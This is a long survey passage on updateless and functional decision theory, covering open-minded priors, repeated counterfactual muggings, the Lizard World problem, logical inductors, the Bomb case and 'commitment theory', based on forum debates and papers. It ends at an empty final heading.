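A new possibility may also change an agent's beliefs about old ones. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, a preliminary note by Schipper (2025), describes an agent that has several candidate priors and uses the one in which it has most confidence. If it is even slightly less than fully confident in that prior, becoming aware of something new may lead it to drop the prior altogether. Sterkenburg and de Heide raised a related worry about open-minded Bayesianism, the theory of learning from which Macé and colleagues took their term. They showed that this theory loses a standard guarantee that an agent's beliefs will come to agree with the true hypothesis, but they offered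 a modified theory that keeps a version of the guarantee.

It is also not always clear what counts as awareness growth. When the predictor dares, Alice gets a new idea and, at the same time, strong evidence that it is true. She is supposed to keep the idea and ignore the evidence, but to do that she needs to work out how likely the idea would have seemed without the event that suggested it.

Mathematical facts make this harder. Suppose a predictor shows an agent the proof of a theorem it had never heard of, then uses that theorem for a logical mugging. To decide whether to pay, an open-minded agent would have to work out what probability it should have given the theorem if it had thought of it at time 0. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone can separate empirical from logical evidence cleanly enough to reconstruct such a prior. One of the paper's authors agreed that nobody knows how to assign prior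 probabilities to logical claims, but saw this as a problem for every decision theory that relies on them. This is a fair defence of open-mindedness against its updateless rivals, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to pay.

### What is left of the commitment

Open-minded Alice may revise her plans whenever a new idea occurs to her, but she still ignores a great deal that would move an updateful agent. She would pay in the ordinary counterfactual mugging, because she knew from the start that the coin might land heads, and seeing heads adds no new possibility. In Chicken, she will drive into a crash if her revised *p* is small enough. She is committed to a standard for choosing policies, and she can keep to it while changing her plans. This comes close to Meacham's proposal that an agent should follow the strategy favoured by the beliefs it ought to have had at the beginning.

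A commitment that Alice may revise when she thinks of new possibilities is harder for others to rely on. To know what she will do, an opponent has to predict which ideas may occur to her and what prior she will then think she should have had. Her plan to dare in all circumstances deters a normal predictor only if she would keep the plan after thinking of crazy predictors.

One critic in the discussion thought that being able to revoke a commitment simply throws away value in Chicken, and that Alice should deal with her ignorance when she first commits by reserving some probability for the possibility that all her hypotheses are wrong. The reply in defense of the paper was that she should indeed do this, and that it might make her less willing to commit to daring, but that she would still have to decide what to do when she thought of a particular hypothesis she had not foreseen.

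An agent can change its prior through reflection without discovering a new hypothesis. In the discussion under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski's later case for open-mindedness, a co-author of the 2023 paper explained that the original idea also allowed an agent to revise its prior after thinking about how agents should set priors. Another participant doubted that there is a general way to tell which revisions are safe. On this view, an agent that changes its prior because it has noticed it is in a bad world is no longer updateless and loses the strategic benefits.

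An open-minded agent might therefore want to become closed-minded, by modifying itself to follow one known policy from then on. Macé and colleagues don't settle when it would do so, but they think at least one of three things would have to be true: staying open-minded takes more computing power, the agent fears that open-mindedness would lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others treat a closed-minded agent differently, for example because its policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

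Demski and colleagues' theorem about UDT1.1 doesn't rule out this use for self-modification, because its fairness assumption may fail if others find a closed mind easier to simulate and therefore respond to it differently. The fear of acquiring unwelcome beliefs is a separate difficulty, because an agent with a fixed prior never has to ask whether it trusts the prior it will use later.

Alice's own choice would depend on how she regards her future ideas. At time 0 she believes that every predictor is normal. If she could foresee that a dare would give her an idea that made her swerve, then by that prior keeping an open mind would be worth −1 and closing it 0, so she would close it. But she may suspect that her picture of the game is incomplete and that a later idea will correct a real mistake. If so, she has reason to defer to her later self, who will know of more possibilities. She can't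 examine the idea to find out whether it would mislead or correct her, because she hasn't had it yet. Macé and colleagues say that a proper treatment would have to model an agent's beliefs about what it will believe after its awareness grows, which their framework doesn't do.

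## Learning against a fixed prior, 2024 to 2026

A UDT agent might fail to learn even if its prior covered every possibility, because it keeps judging policies by that prior no matter how much it finds out. Demski illustrated this in August 2024, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, with a counterfactual mugging that never ends.

### One toss, a payment every week

The predictor tosses a coin, it lands heads, and the agent pays $100 as UDT recommends. A week later the predictor returns, explains that it is still using the same toss, and asks for another $100. It will do this every week for ever. If the coin had landed tails, it would have come just as often, and would have handed over $10,000 in every week in which it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. (In Demski's own version the agent pays on tails.)

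According to the agent's prior, paying in any week is worth $4,950 more than refusing. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, values every dollar equally, and discounts later weeks enough to keep the total finite. Choosing between paying for ever and refusing for ever is then the original choice with larger sums, so a UDT agent never stops paying.

Demski suspected that many readers who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week. For readers who wouldn't feel foolish, he replaced the coin with a single binary digit of pi, the same one every week, and asked whether the other value of the digit would still seem just as real.

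Several commenters were not persuaded by the coin example. One compared it to a single mugging with a recurring payment. Another asked why the predictor should keep returning when it could raise the stakes instead, since the agent learns nothing relevant between visits. Demski accepted that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition. The commenters seem right about the coin, because someone who thinks the first payment is a good deal has no new reason to think worse of the tenth. The digit is a harder case, since an agent could have worked it out in the meantime. One commenter wondered whether the agent should stop paying on the day it would have discovered the digit on its own.

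### Lizard World

Demski's more persuasive example begins with the question of how an agent comes to have a prior that fits its problem. Descriptions of the mugging simply give the agent one, but a real agent would have been around for some time and gathered evidence that it was now facing a mugging. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* adds that UDT recommends paying only if nothing else in the agent's prior would sway it.

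Suppose the prior gives a 50% probability to Earth and 50% to Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They reward any agent whose policy is to act as an updateful theory recommends, even if the agent would do so only on Earth. (They make an exception for their own offer, which is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging.) On Earth, the predictor asks an updateless agent to pay on heads. Under the prior, a policy of paying has an expected gain of ½ × $4,950 and an expected loss of half the lizards' reward. If that reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent refuses to pay, although it knows that it is on Earth and will never meet the lizards.

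Lowering the probability of Lizard World only raises the amount the lizards must offer to change what the agent does on Earth. At 1%, they must offer more than 99 × $4,950, or about $490,000.

UDT faces a dilemma over how broad its prior should be. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, because evidence can't make it believe in a world to which its prior gave no weight. But a broad prior is likely to include many strange worlds whose inhabitants respond to what the agent would do elsewhere. An updateful agent can ignore such a world once it has evidence that it is somewhere else, but a UDT agent with the same evidence can still act for the sake of the strange world.

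One commenter doubted that the problem was special to UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian who gave a high probability to a God who rewards people after death for avoiding apples would never eat one either. Demski thought that UDT had both this problem and the lizard problem, and that the lizard problem was harder to deal with. The Bayesian may never see any evidence about what happens after death. An agent on Earth has plenty of evidence that it is not in Lizard World, but UDT still gives that world its original weight.

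If there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, the lizards have less influence. They might have to spread a limited reward over the agent's conduct in many worlds, so that little of it depends on what the agent does on Earth. Demski noted that they could avoid this by rewarding only agents that refuse in every world.

Another commenter pointed out that a broad prior might also contain worlds that penalize whatever the lizards reward. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case when he wrote that UDT with a broad prior will probably not learn. He still expected that, unless someone designed the prior to prevent it, alternative worlds would in many situations influence the agent more than what it knows about its own world. This weaker claim is enough for his purpose, since the opposing rewards would have to cancel almost exactly in every decision for the agent to act on what it knows.

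### Learning-UDT and Eventual Learning

Demski stated two conditions that would rule out this kind of failure. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the probabilities it would have if it updated on everything it observed up to time *n*.

An agent satisfies Learning-UDT if, for every *n*, there is a time *t*ₙ after which all its decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ. The agent must therefore eventually act as UDT recommends given its original prior, P₀, and given each updated set of probabilities, so all of these must end up recommending the same acts. When a reader asked whether an agent could satisfy the condition by agreeing with each Pₙ once and moving on, Demski clarified that the agreement has to last.

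Under Eventual Learning, the agent at time *t* follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where *f*(*t*) increases without bound. The agent may lag far behind its evidence, but it eventually updates on every observation.

Suppose *f*(*t*) is *t*/10, rounded down, and the agent first sees the coin in week 1. In weeks 1 to 9 it uses P₀, so it pays. From week 10 it uses probabilities that include the toss and stops paying. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, the agent would pay every time the coin landed heads, because the probabilities it used would never include that week's toss. Demski wanted this combination of learning from old tosses and paying on new ones. An agent with *f*(*t*) = *t* would also satisfy Eventual Learning, but it would be fully updateful and never pay.

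No agent can satisfy Learning-UDT in the repeated mugging. Each week, paying is better under P₀ and refusing is better under P₁, so no decision maximizes expected utility under both. The condition therefore restricts the prior as well as the agent. It can hold only if the agent never faces a situation in which, by its prior, its actions in one branch never stop affecting another.

Demski compared this restriction to a common assumption in research on learning, that the environment contains no deadly traps. Researchers make that assumption without believing it, because an agent that might die from any experiment cannot safely explore. Demski also suspected that agents with limited computing power might satisfy the restriction automatically, because they can hold only finitely many specific beliefs about such links at once. Whether any prior is broad enough for learning and still satisfies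 Learning-UDT remained an open problem.

Eventual Learning has its own drawback, which is that it again gives the agent a use for commitment devices. Before the toss, the agent with *f*(*t*) = *t*/10 expects to stop paying in week 10, and by its prior it loses an expected $4,950 every week after that. It would therefore gladly sign a contract to keep paying. Demski used Eventual Learning mainly to show that applications of UDT implicitly assume an agent that has learned what problem it faces. He did not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

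### Whose prior is the right one

The best reply comes from Demski's imagined critic, who warned that updating agents will want to modify themselves. UDT departs from what looks best in the agent's own branch only when the prior gives a good reason to, such as a large reward in another branch. Eventual Learning requires the agent to ignore that reason after a while. The alternative is to give the agent a prior that leaves out lasting links between branches, but if reality allows such links, the agent will be deluded.

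Demski conceded that Lizard Worlds and endless muggings are possible, but answered that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good. In a puzzle, the author stipulates that the coin is fair, but nobody does this for an agent in the real world or for the people who build it.

He then asked what prior designers should choose if they knew exactly what humans value and could build a working UDT system. The critic wanted to give it the humans' own prior, because a broader one would make it sacrifice human interests for the sake of worlds that nobody believes in. But people don't know exactly what their prior is. Suppose they had narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe by the standards of the other, and the AI could find out which was theirs. The critic agreed that the AI should update on what it found. Demski replied that people are in the same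 position, since they are still working out which prior to use.

The forum member cousin_it objected that ordinary UDT already handles such cases. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. The best policy according to the prior is to do the calculation and open the envelope it indicates. The agent doesn't need to change its prior, because its policy can depend on the result.

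Demski's answer used an agent that is unsure whether it values rainbows or puppies. It gives each hypothesis a probability of one half and will find out which is true before it acts. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are what matters. Usually the agent should find out and act accordingly. But some hypotheses may be what Demski called "nosy neighbors", which assign value to what happens in other possible worlds as well as their own. If both hypotheses count both worlds equally, the expected values change:

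| Policy | Each hypothesis counts its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever turns out not to matter | 0 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, the best policy is to make rainbows whatever the agent discovers. The same can happen when an agent is unsure which prior is correct.

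Demski thought it could make sense to value rainbows in a world where one doesn't value them, for example if an agent cares about mathematical facts that describe what goes on in other worlds, but his argument doesn't depend on this. A broad prior contains a great deal of nonsense, which is hard to remove before learning which parts are nonsense. Someone who included the rainbow hypothesis only to avoid overlooking anything has less reason to obey it than someone who really cares about rainbows in every possible world, who can accept the right-hand column as one more counterfactual mugging.

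The participant who doubted that any general way exists to tell safe revisions of a prior from unsafe ones pointed out that other agents might punish an agent for updating on which prior it endorses. Demski was willing to assume that they usually don't. He hoped that an agent in the repeated mugging could pay a limited number of times, and so gain something from being updateless without giving up too much in one branch. The participant answered that this divides the decisions into two groups but leaves the same trade-off in each decision. That is true, but an agent that pays for nine weeks and then stops does limit its losses if its prior turns out to be bad.

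### Hypotheses that bargain

Demski also considered a suggestion from Scott Garrabrant and a forum member called Diffractor. An agent could treat its hypotheses as parties to a negotiation and choose the policy they would agree on, instead of averaging over them with fixed weights.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* works through a small example in which the agent has $500 and the predictor will come five times, using the same toss each time. The agent chooses how often to pay to maximize the product of its final wealth in the two branches. This matches the Nash bargaining solution if both branches end with nothing when bargaining fails.

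| Payments | Wealth if tails | Wealth if heads | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an ordinary UDT agent that valued money linearly would pay all five times, for an average of $25,250. The ordinary agent would be willing to stop at two payments only if its prior gave tails a weight of about 1%, at which each payment just breaks even. Bargaining can therefore give the two sides of a fair coin very unequal weights.

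The example depends heavily on what happens if bargaining fails. If both branches would then keep their $500, the heads branch would never agree to pay, because it would only lose money. Demski recognized that the heads branch gains nothing in a single mugging, and asked readers to imagine the payments as part of a larger bargain in which it does gain. He also hoped that bargaining could justify mostly ignoring Lizard World, since he considered it greedy for a hypothesis to constrain conduct in every other world. He called all this "hand-wavy" and listed finding a sensible version of the theory as an open problem.

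### Updating on computations only

An agent could limit what it is updateless about instead of changing how the prior works. One commenter on Demski's essay favoured relying on the prior about physics while learning freely about logic. They believed that a precise version of this would imply something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it. Soto had discussed a similar proposal earlier in 2024, in which an agent is updateless about observations but updates on computations.

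The proposal is appealing because clear thinking never puts the agent at a disadvantage, as it can in a commitment race. However, the agent refuses to pay in the logical mugging once it has computed the digit. The participant who made the proposal accepted this loss because they doubted that such games would be common.

The claim that clear thinking never counts against such an agent also has an exception. Suppose the agent knows that the game is coming and has not computed the digit. If it does not compute the digit, it will pay, and it expects $5,050. If it computes the digit first, it expects $100, so it prefers not to compute it.

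One of Soto's two objections was that no sharp line separates learning by computation from learning by observation, a point he associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine. For example, an agent might do a sum in its head or read the answer from a calculator. If the calculator counts as part of the world, the agent pays after reading the digit, but if someone builds the same calculator into the agent, it refuses. The proposal's defender replied that one can draw the line by specifying a prior over possible worlds and a channel through which observations arrive, then counting everything the agent works out internally as computation. This gives each agent a definite rule, though two agents may still draw the line in different places. Soto himself was unsure that the philosophical difficulty would matter in practice.

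Soto was more worried that other agents might not follow the rule. In Chicken, a driver that ignores what it works out about its opponent can take advantage of one that acts on what it works out. If Soto were confident that everyone else would give up this advantage, he would too. But he thought that capable agents might start with different priors and make commitments before their beliefs converged. The defender didn't see why it should be a problem if some agents were updateless about logic. In Chicken, at least, it is a problem for agents that update, because they will be the ones to swerve.

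The proposal also does not solve the Lizard World problem, because an agent learns by observation that it is on Earth, and it is still updateless about that fact.

### UDT1.01

Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, tried to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. The sequence distinguishes plannable observations, for which an agent can write down a response in advance, from unplanned ones, which include the results of the agent's own thinking. For instance, before an agent can write "pay" next to "heads" in its table of responses, it has to estimate how much paying would influence the predictor, and the estimate it reaches affects what it writes. If the agent tries to plan for every estimate it might reach, the table becomes much larger, and filling in the new entries takes further unplanned calculations. Diffractor concluded that no agent can plan its reaction to everything, and that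 an agent has to learn how to act as if it weren't learning.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* gives an argument for waiting, contrary to the usual case for early commitment. Suppose an agent expects to find out later which of two acts is worth 10 and which is worth nothing. Either act has an expected value of 5 if the agent chooses now, but it gets 10 if it waits. Under certain assumptions, a logical inductor will come to believe that thinking longer before deciding is better. The most doubtful assumption is that committing to an act now is worth no more than the value the agent expects to assign to that act later if it waits. This assumption fails when an opponent can see present commitments but is too simple to predict later choices, like the clerk who checks a register of contracts. It also fails when the agent's later estimates will be predictably wrong.

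The essay divides the effects of an act according to which beliefs the agent should use to judge them. For ordinary effects on the future, the agent should use its present beliefs. For effects on its past, it should use the beliefs of the earlier self that thought it was affected, such as the hitchhiker still in the desert. For effects on other branches, it should use the beliefs of its latest self that did not yet know which branch it was in. A final term corrects for cases where the earlier self expected the later one to overlook the special power of early commitments.

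An even earlier self would be a poor judge of other branches, because it would prefer to wait and commit when it knew more. A more recent self has already seen how the coin landed and no longer cares about the other branch. A self in the other branch can't bind the agent, and in mathematical cases there may be no fact about what that self would have believed.

In the ordinary mugging, the agent therefore consults its self from just before it saw the coin, and it pays. When the mugging depends on a digit of pi, it consults its self from before it worked out the digit. This rule is more definite than Demski's earlier method of policy selection, which left the programmer to choose how early the agent should stop thinking. The rule works less well when the answer emerges gradually, as in the mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, because it isn't clear when the agent began to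 count as knowing the answer.

The rule also seems to give no reason to stop paying in the repeated mugging, since the latest self that hadn't seen the coin is the same one every week. However, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* treats earlier selves' wishes as considerations to weigh, not as absolute constraints. An agent that has made a promise worth one life can break it if it learns that keeping it would destroy the world. The sequence also uses a measure of how much an agent's acts can influence its past and other branches. If that influence is limited, ordinary effects will decide most choices. Such a limit could keep Lizard World from determining every choice.

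Diffractor's main result is that, when a small amount of another algorithm is mixed into any way of reacting to plannable observations at one of those observations, mixing in UDT1.01 does at least as well as mixing in any rival. A simplification also reduces how much the agent has to track. With two acts, two possible observations at each step and ten steps, the agent needs roughly two million numbers to track how its conduct in each situation affects every other situation. If it tracks only how later conduct affects its current expectations, it needs about two thousand, though this number still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

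Demski credited Diffractor with at least some progress on making UDT compatible with learning. The result needs assumptions that Diffractor described as worryingly strong, and Diffractor could not simply plug a logical inductor into the algorithm. The planned sequence had ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth. In December 2025, its index listed the first five.

### Formal work in 2025 and 2026

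In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published a paper of theorems about self-modification, which ended with a sketch of how UDT should handle facts that an agent learns by thinking. They noted that a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so a commitment based on them would be arbitrary. They wanted an agent that could overcome a terrible prior when better information arrived, and illustrated this with a mugging in which the agent sees some evidence first.

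The coin in their example has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. The predictor tosses it several times as a demonstration for the agent, then once more to decide the outcome. On heads it asks for $10, and on tails it pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration. The agent should then use the demonstration to estimate the probability of heads, and pay if the estimate is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row the estimate is 11/12, so it refuses. After nine heads and one tail it is 10/12, so it pays.

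Suppose instead that the predictor averages over every demonstration the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. Let *q* be the prior probability of a particular demonstration. A policy of paying after that demonstration adds ½ × 100 × *q* = 50*q* to the expected reward and costs at most 10*q*. The agent should therefore pay even after ten heads in a row.

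So the agent should take the demonstration into account exactly when the predictor does, just as an agent should use a hint about a hidden bit only if the predictor holds the hint fixed. Demski and colleagues generalized this by dividing the expected utility of an act φ among the observations *o* that the agent might make:

E(*u* | φ) = Σ P(*o* | φ) × E(*u* | φ, *o*)

If an act φ hardly changes either the probabilities of the observations or the expected utility in branches other than the agent's own, UDT chooses as an updateful theory would. The researchers wanted the same to hold for calculations but had not found a way to achieve it.

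One obstacle was defining what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. The paper proposed treating the agent's entire state of belief as the observation, so that a policy gives an act for every state of belief. A logical inductor can't do this directly, because each day it assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be longer than any of the sentences it covers. Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work that the paper describes, extended the inductor's probabilities to such long sentences so that each day's change of belief counts as an ordinary Bayesian update. This gives the agent earlier probabilities to return to, which logical inductors had lacked.

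The agent must also be able to estimate what would follow if it responded to one of these huge belief states with a certain act. Demski and colleagues conjectured that two further requirements would help. The first is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. The second, proposed by Soto, is that an agent that believes a general statement should believe its instances to the same extent, even when they are too long for it to have considered. Soto and Demski had already specified a version of UDT for logical inductors in 2023, but the 2025 paper describes it as not very good.

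*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the later draft on self-modification, tries to avoid relying on agents that know everything their beliefs imply. Its main version assumes that what the agent does on one observation is no evidence of what it does on another. Without this assumption, the agent can prefer the worse of two acts. Suppose one act is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does on another observation, and its rival is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first act is better in either case. But if choosing it is evidence of the bad response on the other observation, and choosing the rival is evidence of the good one, the agent will value the first act at 0.2 and the rival at 0.8. The draft offers two ways to drop the assumption. The agent can settle for a weaker kind of optimality under a condition it can check for itself, or it can be required to explore.

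These proposals partly answer when an agent should use what it has worked out. If a predictor takes a calculation into account, the agent should too. Eisenstat's construction partly answers what counts as an observation, and Diffractor's rule suggests whose beliefs to consult. None of them specifies what an agent's first beliefs about mathematics should be, or which of its calculations a predictor would hold fixed while imagining a different digit of pi. They also don't specify how soon an agent should stop paying for a digit it computed long ago. Eventual Learning requires the agent to stop at some point, but if its *f* grows slowly enough, it could keep paying for a million years.

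## Whether acting on the policy is rational or only keeps a commitment, 2018 to 2026

An updateless agent that has lost the coin toss pays $100 and gets nothing for it. Paying may be rational because the best policy includes it, or it may be irrational even though the agent was right to become the kind of agent that pays. The agent behaves the same way on either view. Philosophers have argued about which view is correct mainly in connection with functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT.

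### Functional decision theory

FDT treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function that predictors may also compute. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presented it as a rival to CDT and EDT. A CDT agent asks which act would bring about the best outcome, while an FDT agent, according to *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), asks which output of its decision function would do so. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives the FDT value of an act *a* as Σ P(*s* † *a*) × U(*a*, *s*), where P(*s* † *a*) is the probability of a state *s* on the supposition that the agent's algorithm returns *a*. If a predictor has computed the same function, supposing a different output also means supposing a different prediction.

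In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, Demski described FDT as an umbrella term for the kind of theory developed at MIRI. He said it was vague partly on purpose and UDT was a more concrete example. Wei Dai doesn't mind people counting FDT as a version of UDT, but he declined to co-author the FDT paper. He thought ordinary conditional probabilities might replace FDT's suppositions about a function returning something it doesn't return.

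Several of MacAskill's objections concern these suppositions. Suppose Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, and a predictor bases her predictions on nationality. She isn't running the agent's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, even though the case for taking one didn't seem to depend on how she predicts. It may also be unclear whether two systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer might be computing something different, or it might use the sign to mean "positive". In response, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) deliberately gives no definition of when two algorithms are the same.

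These are serious problems for FDT, but an updateless version of EDT would avoid them and still recommend paying in the mugging, so the question of whether paying is rational would remain.

### Schwarz on blackmail

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and later explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his main example, a blackmailer threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless the agent pays $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the agent is certain it will never face a similar situation again. FDT tells the agent to refuse, because agents that refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz called this advice insane because the threat has already arrived and can no longer be avoided.

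Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 and threatens the agent with ruin, which would cost it $1,000,000. If he threatens almost everyone who would pay, a policy of paying costs about $1 on average. A policy of refusing costs less on average if he mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million refusers. But once the agent has received the threat, it loses $1,000,000 by refusing and $1 by paying.

Schwarz admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises, but he disputed the claim that FDT agents do better, because which agents do better depends on how one counts. Among agents who face the same threat, those who pay do better, but agents known to refuse receive fewer threats over a lifetime. When a commenter pressed this point, Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he preferred to compare theories across many decision problems, regardless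 of how the problems came about. That test leaves out what UDT takes into account, so it can't settle the dispute either.

He also gave a case where he thought FDT agents do not do better in any sense. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he values existing even if he is miserable. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having children. An updateless agent seems to have this reason to have children only if its prior leaves open whether it exists, as with the agent whose creator wanted flowers.

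Schwarz suggested that agents could also be built to resist blackmail by changing what they want. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. It needs no resolution to refuse, because it prefers refusing when the threat arrives. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought such situations practically never arise.

### The Bomb case

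MacAskill described a case with higher stakes, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes Left. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that it would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again face a situation in which anyone has predicted its actions.

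Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss the agent would consider as bad as burning to death. The costs of the two responses to seeing a bomb are then as follows:

| Response to seeing a bomb | Expected cost by the prior | Cost once the agent sees the bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take Left | *D* ÷ 10²⁴ | *D* |
| Take Right | about $100 | $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy by the prior unless *D* is above $10²⁶, which is far more than all the money in the world. Once the agent has seen the bomb, taking Right is better whenever *D* is above $100. FDT recommends Left, while CDT and EDT recommend Right.

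MacAskill concluded that FDT violates a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of the outcome of each act must choose the act with the best outcome. Paying in the counterfactual mugging and paying the driver after reaching town also violate this principle. Anyone who accepts it must therefore reject UDT even without considering Bomb, which mainly shows how much an agent can lose by violating the principle.

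The case is an objection to UDT only if the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box instead, the predictor learned only what the agent does when there is no bomb. As one reply to MacAskill pointed out, UDT then recommends Right when there is a bomb, and the conflict disappears.

Demski replied that Left is optimal by the problem's own probabilities. He argued that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way of predictably putting agents into it, and should judge agents by how well they do under that whole arrangement. In Bomb, nearly every agent that would take Left finds an empty box and saves $100. Another defender compared the critic to a gambler who has lost a trillion-trillion-to-one bet and complains that the bet now looks foolish.

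MacAskill objected to judging by the prior at all. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tried both and preferred hummus. MacAskill argued that avocado is still the better choice according to that person's prior. Demski answered that the best policy according to the prior is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. Wei Dai's urn example showed that this reply is correct. The bomb differs from the sandwiches because its presence depends on how the agent would respond to it.

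The gambler comparison is weaker because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent can still take Right. The agent is more like a gambler deciding whether to pay a debt that nobody can collect. Critics can accept everything Demski says about the arrangement and still ask why it should matter to an agent that has read the note.

One answer is that the agent may not be real. A reply to Schwarz on LessWrong held that a person facing blackmail could be a hypothetical version of himself whom the blackmailer is considering, and that refusing makes this likely. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reports hearing a related argument from many followers of FDT, that the agent might be the predictor's simulation. If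 the simulation also sees a bomb, an agent that would take Left should think it is almost certainly the simulation, since its real counterpart hardly ever sees one. But this gives the agent a reason to take Left only if it cares about saving its counterpart $100. The argument also doesn't help if the predictor used a method that creates nobody who could wonder about being real.

People may resist taking Left partly because they don't believe the stated odds. Suppose the agent's prior gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that the predictor was guessing at random. A policy of taking Left then carries a one-in-2,000 risk of death, and UDT recommends Right to anyone whose *D* is above about $200,000. A real updateless agent would probably take Right. The philosophical problem remains, because MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts.

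### Commitment theory

In July 2026, Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposed a way for the two sides to agree on what to do. The "great commitment" is to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent that has made it refuses blackmail, pays the driver and takes Left, but nobody has to call these acts rational. Under this proposal, decision theory covers which choices are rational, while commitment theory covers how an agent should get its later self to choose irrationally. Some supporters of UDT describe it in a similar way. Schmied quotes Demski and Garrabrant (2019), who wrote that UDT recommends "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do".

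Schmied rewrote Bomb so that the predictor considered exactly what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, and replaced the $100 with a second, harmless bomb that covers the room in glitter. His agent weeps, reaches for the glitter bomb, finds that it can't betray its past self, and takes Left. The scene makes it easier to imagine someone taking Left, but it doesn't give that person a reason to do so.

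Schmied described the great commitment as good by definition, but he left open what it means for something to be "good to have committed to" and made that the main subject of research. He regarded it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment with their life at stake. He also said he prefers a different account. He thinks this one ultimately fails, because a full justification for taking Left raises metaphysical questions about changing the past and alternate realities, which commitment theory was supposed to avoid.

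A commenter objected that the great commitment would make a person updateless only about things learned after making it, like the agent that converted itself on Monday and refused to pay on a coin flipped on Sunday. Under Schmied's broader wording, the agent would work out in every situation what it should have committed to, but only the narrower commitment is good by definition. Schmied thought earlier predictions hardly matter for people, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough. That seems true, but it doesn't help with a digit of pi that someone already knows.

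### Acts and algorithms

MacAskill had also separated the standard for a right act from the best procedure for choosing acts. Checkmate decides who wins at chess, for example, but players trying to win follow rules of thumb about openings and queens. Under what he called Global CDT, one judges acts, characters and rules alike by what they cause. So defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Schmied objected that Global CDT gives an agent that already knows the digit no reason to pay in a logical mugging it didn't anticipate, though MacAskill would presumably not regard that as a fault.

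The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's essay, said he had been hinting at the same point in his academic papers. One of them is a 2025 article in *Theory and Decision* with Ted Shear and Ben Levinstein, who had earlier defended FDT with Soares. Easwaran explained that CDT and EDT assess acts, while FDT assesses whole decision-making algorithms, or what Leonard Savage called one "grand" decision covering every contingency. CDT and FDT judge options by what they would cause, while EDT judges them by what they are correlated with. Easwaran thinks that CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT correctly identifies the rational algorithm. Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act, though people expect it to. He compared this to the conflict between judging each act by its consequences and judging the rules that acts follow.

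This seems the most accurate explanation of why the two sides talk past each other, but the agent in front of the bomb still has to take one of the boxes. If it runs the rational algorithm, it will take Left without asking the other question. If it can ask which of the two standards to follow, it can't use either one to decide without assuming that standard is the right one.

Other writers treat only one of these questions as the real subject. Bentham's Bulldog held that decision theories say which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. One reader complained that this wins the argument by definition. *Coherent Care* argues for a view closer to the designer's. It accepts that decision theory can be useful as advice, but calls it a mistake to treat a decision problem as only the moment of choice.

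### Wei Dai's later doubts

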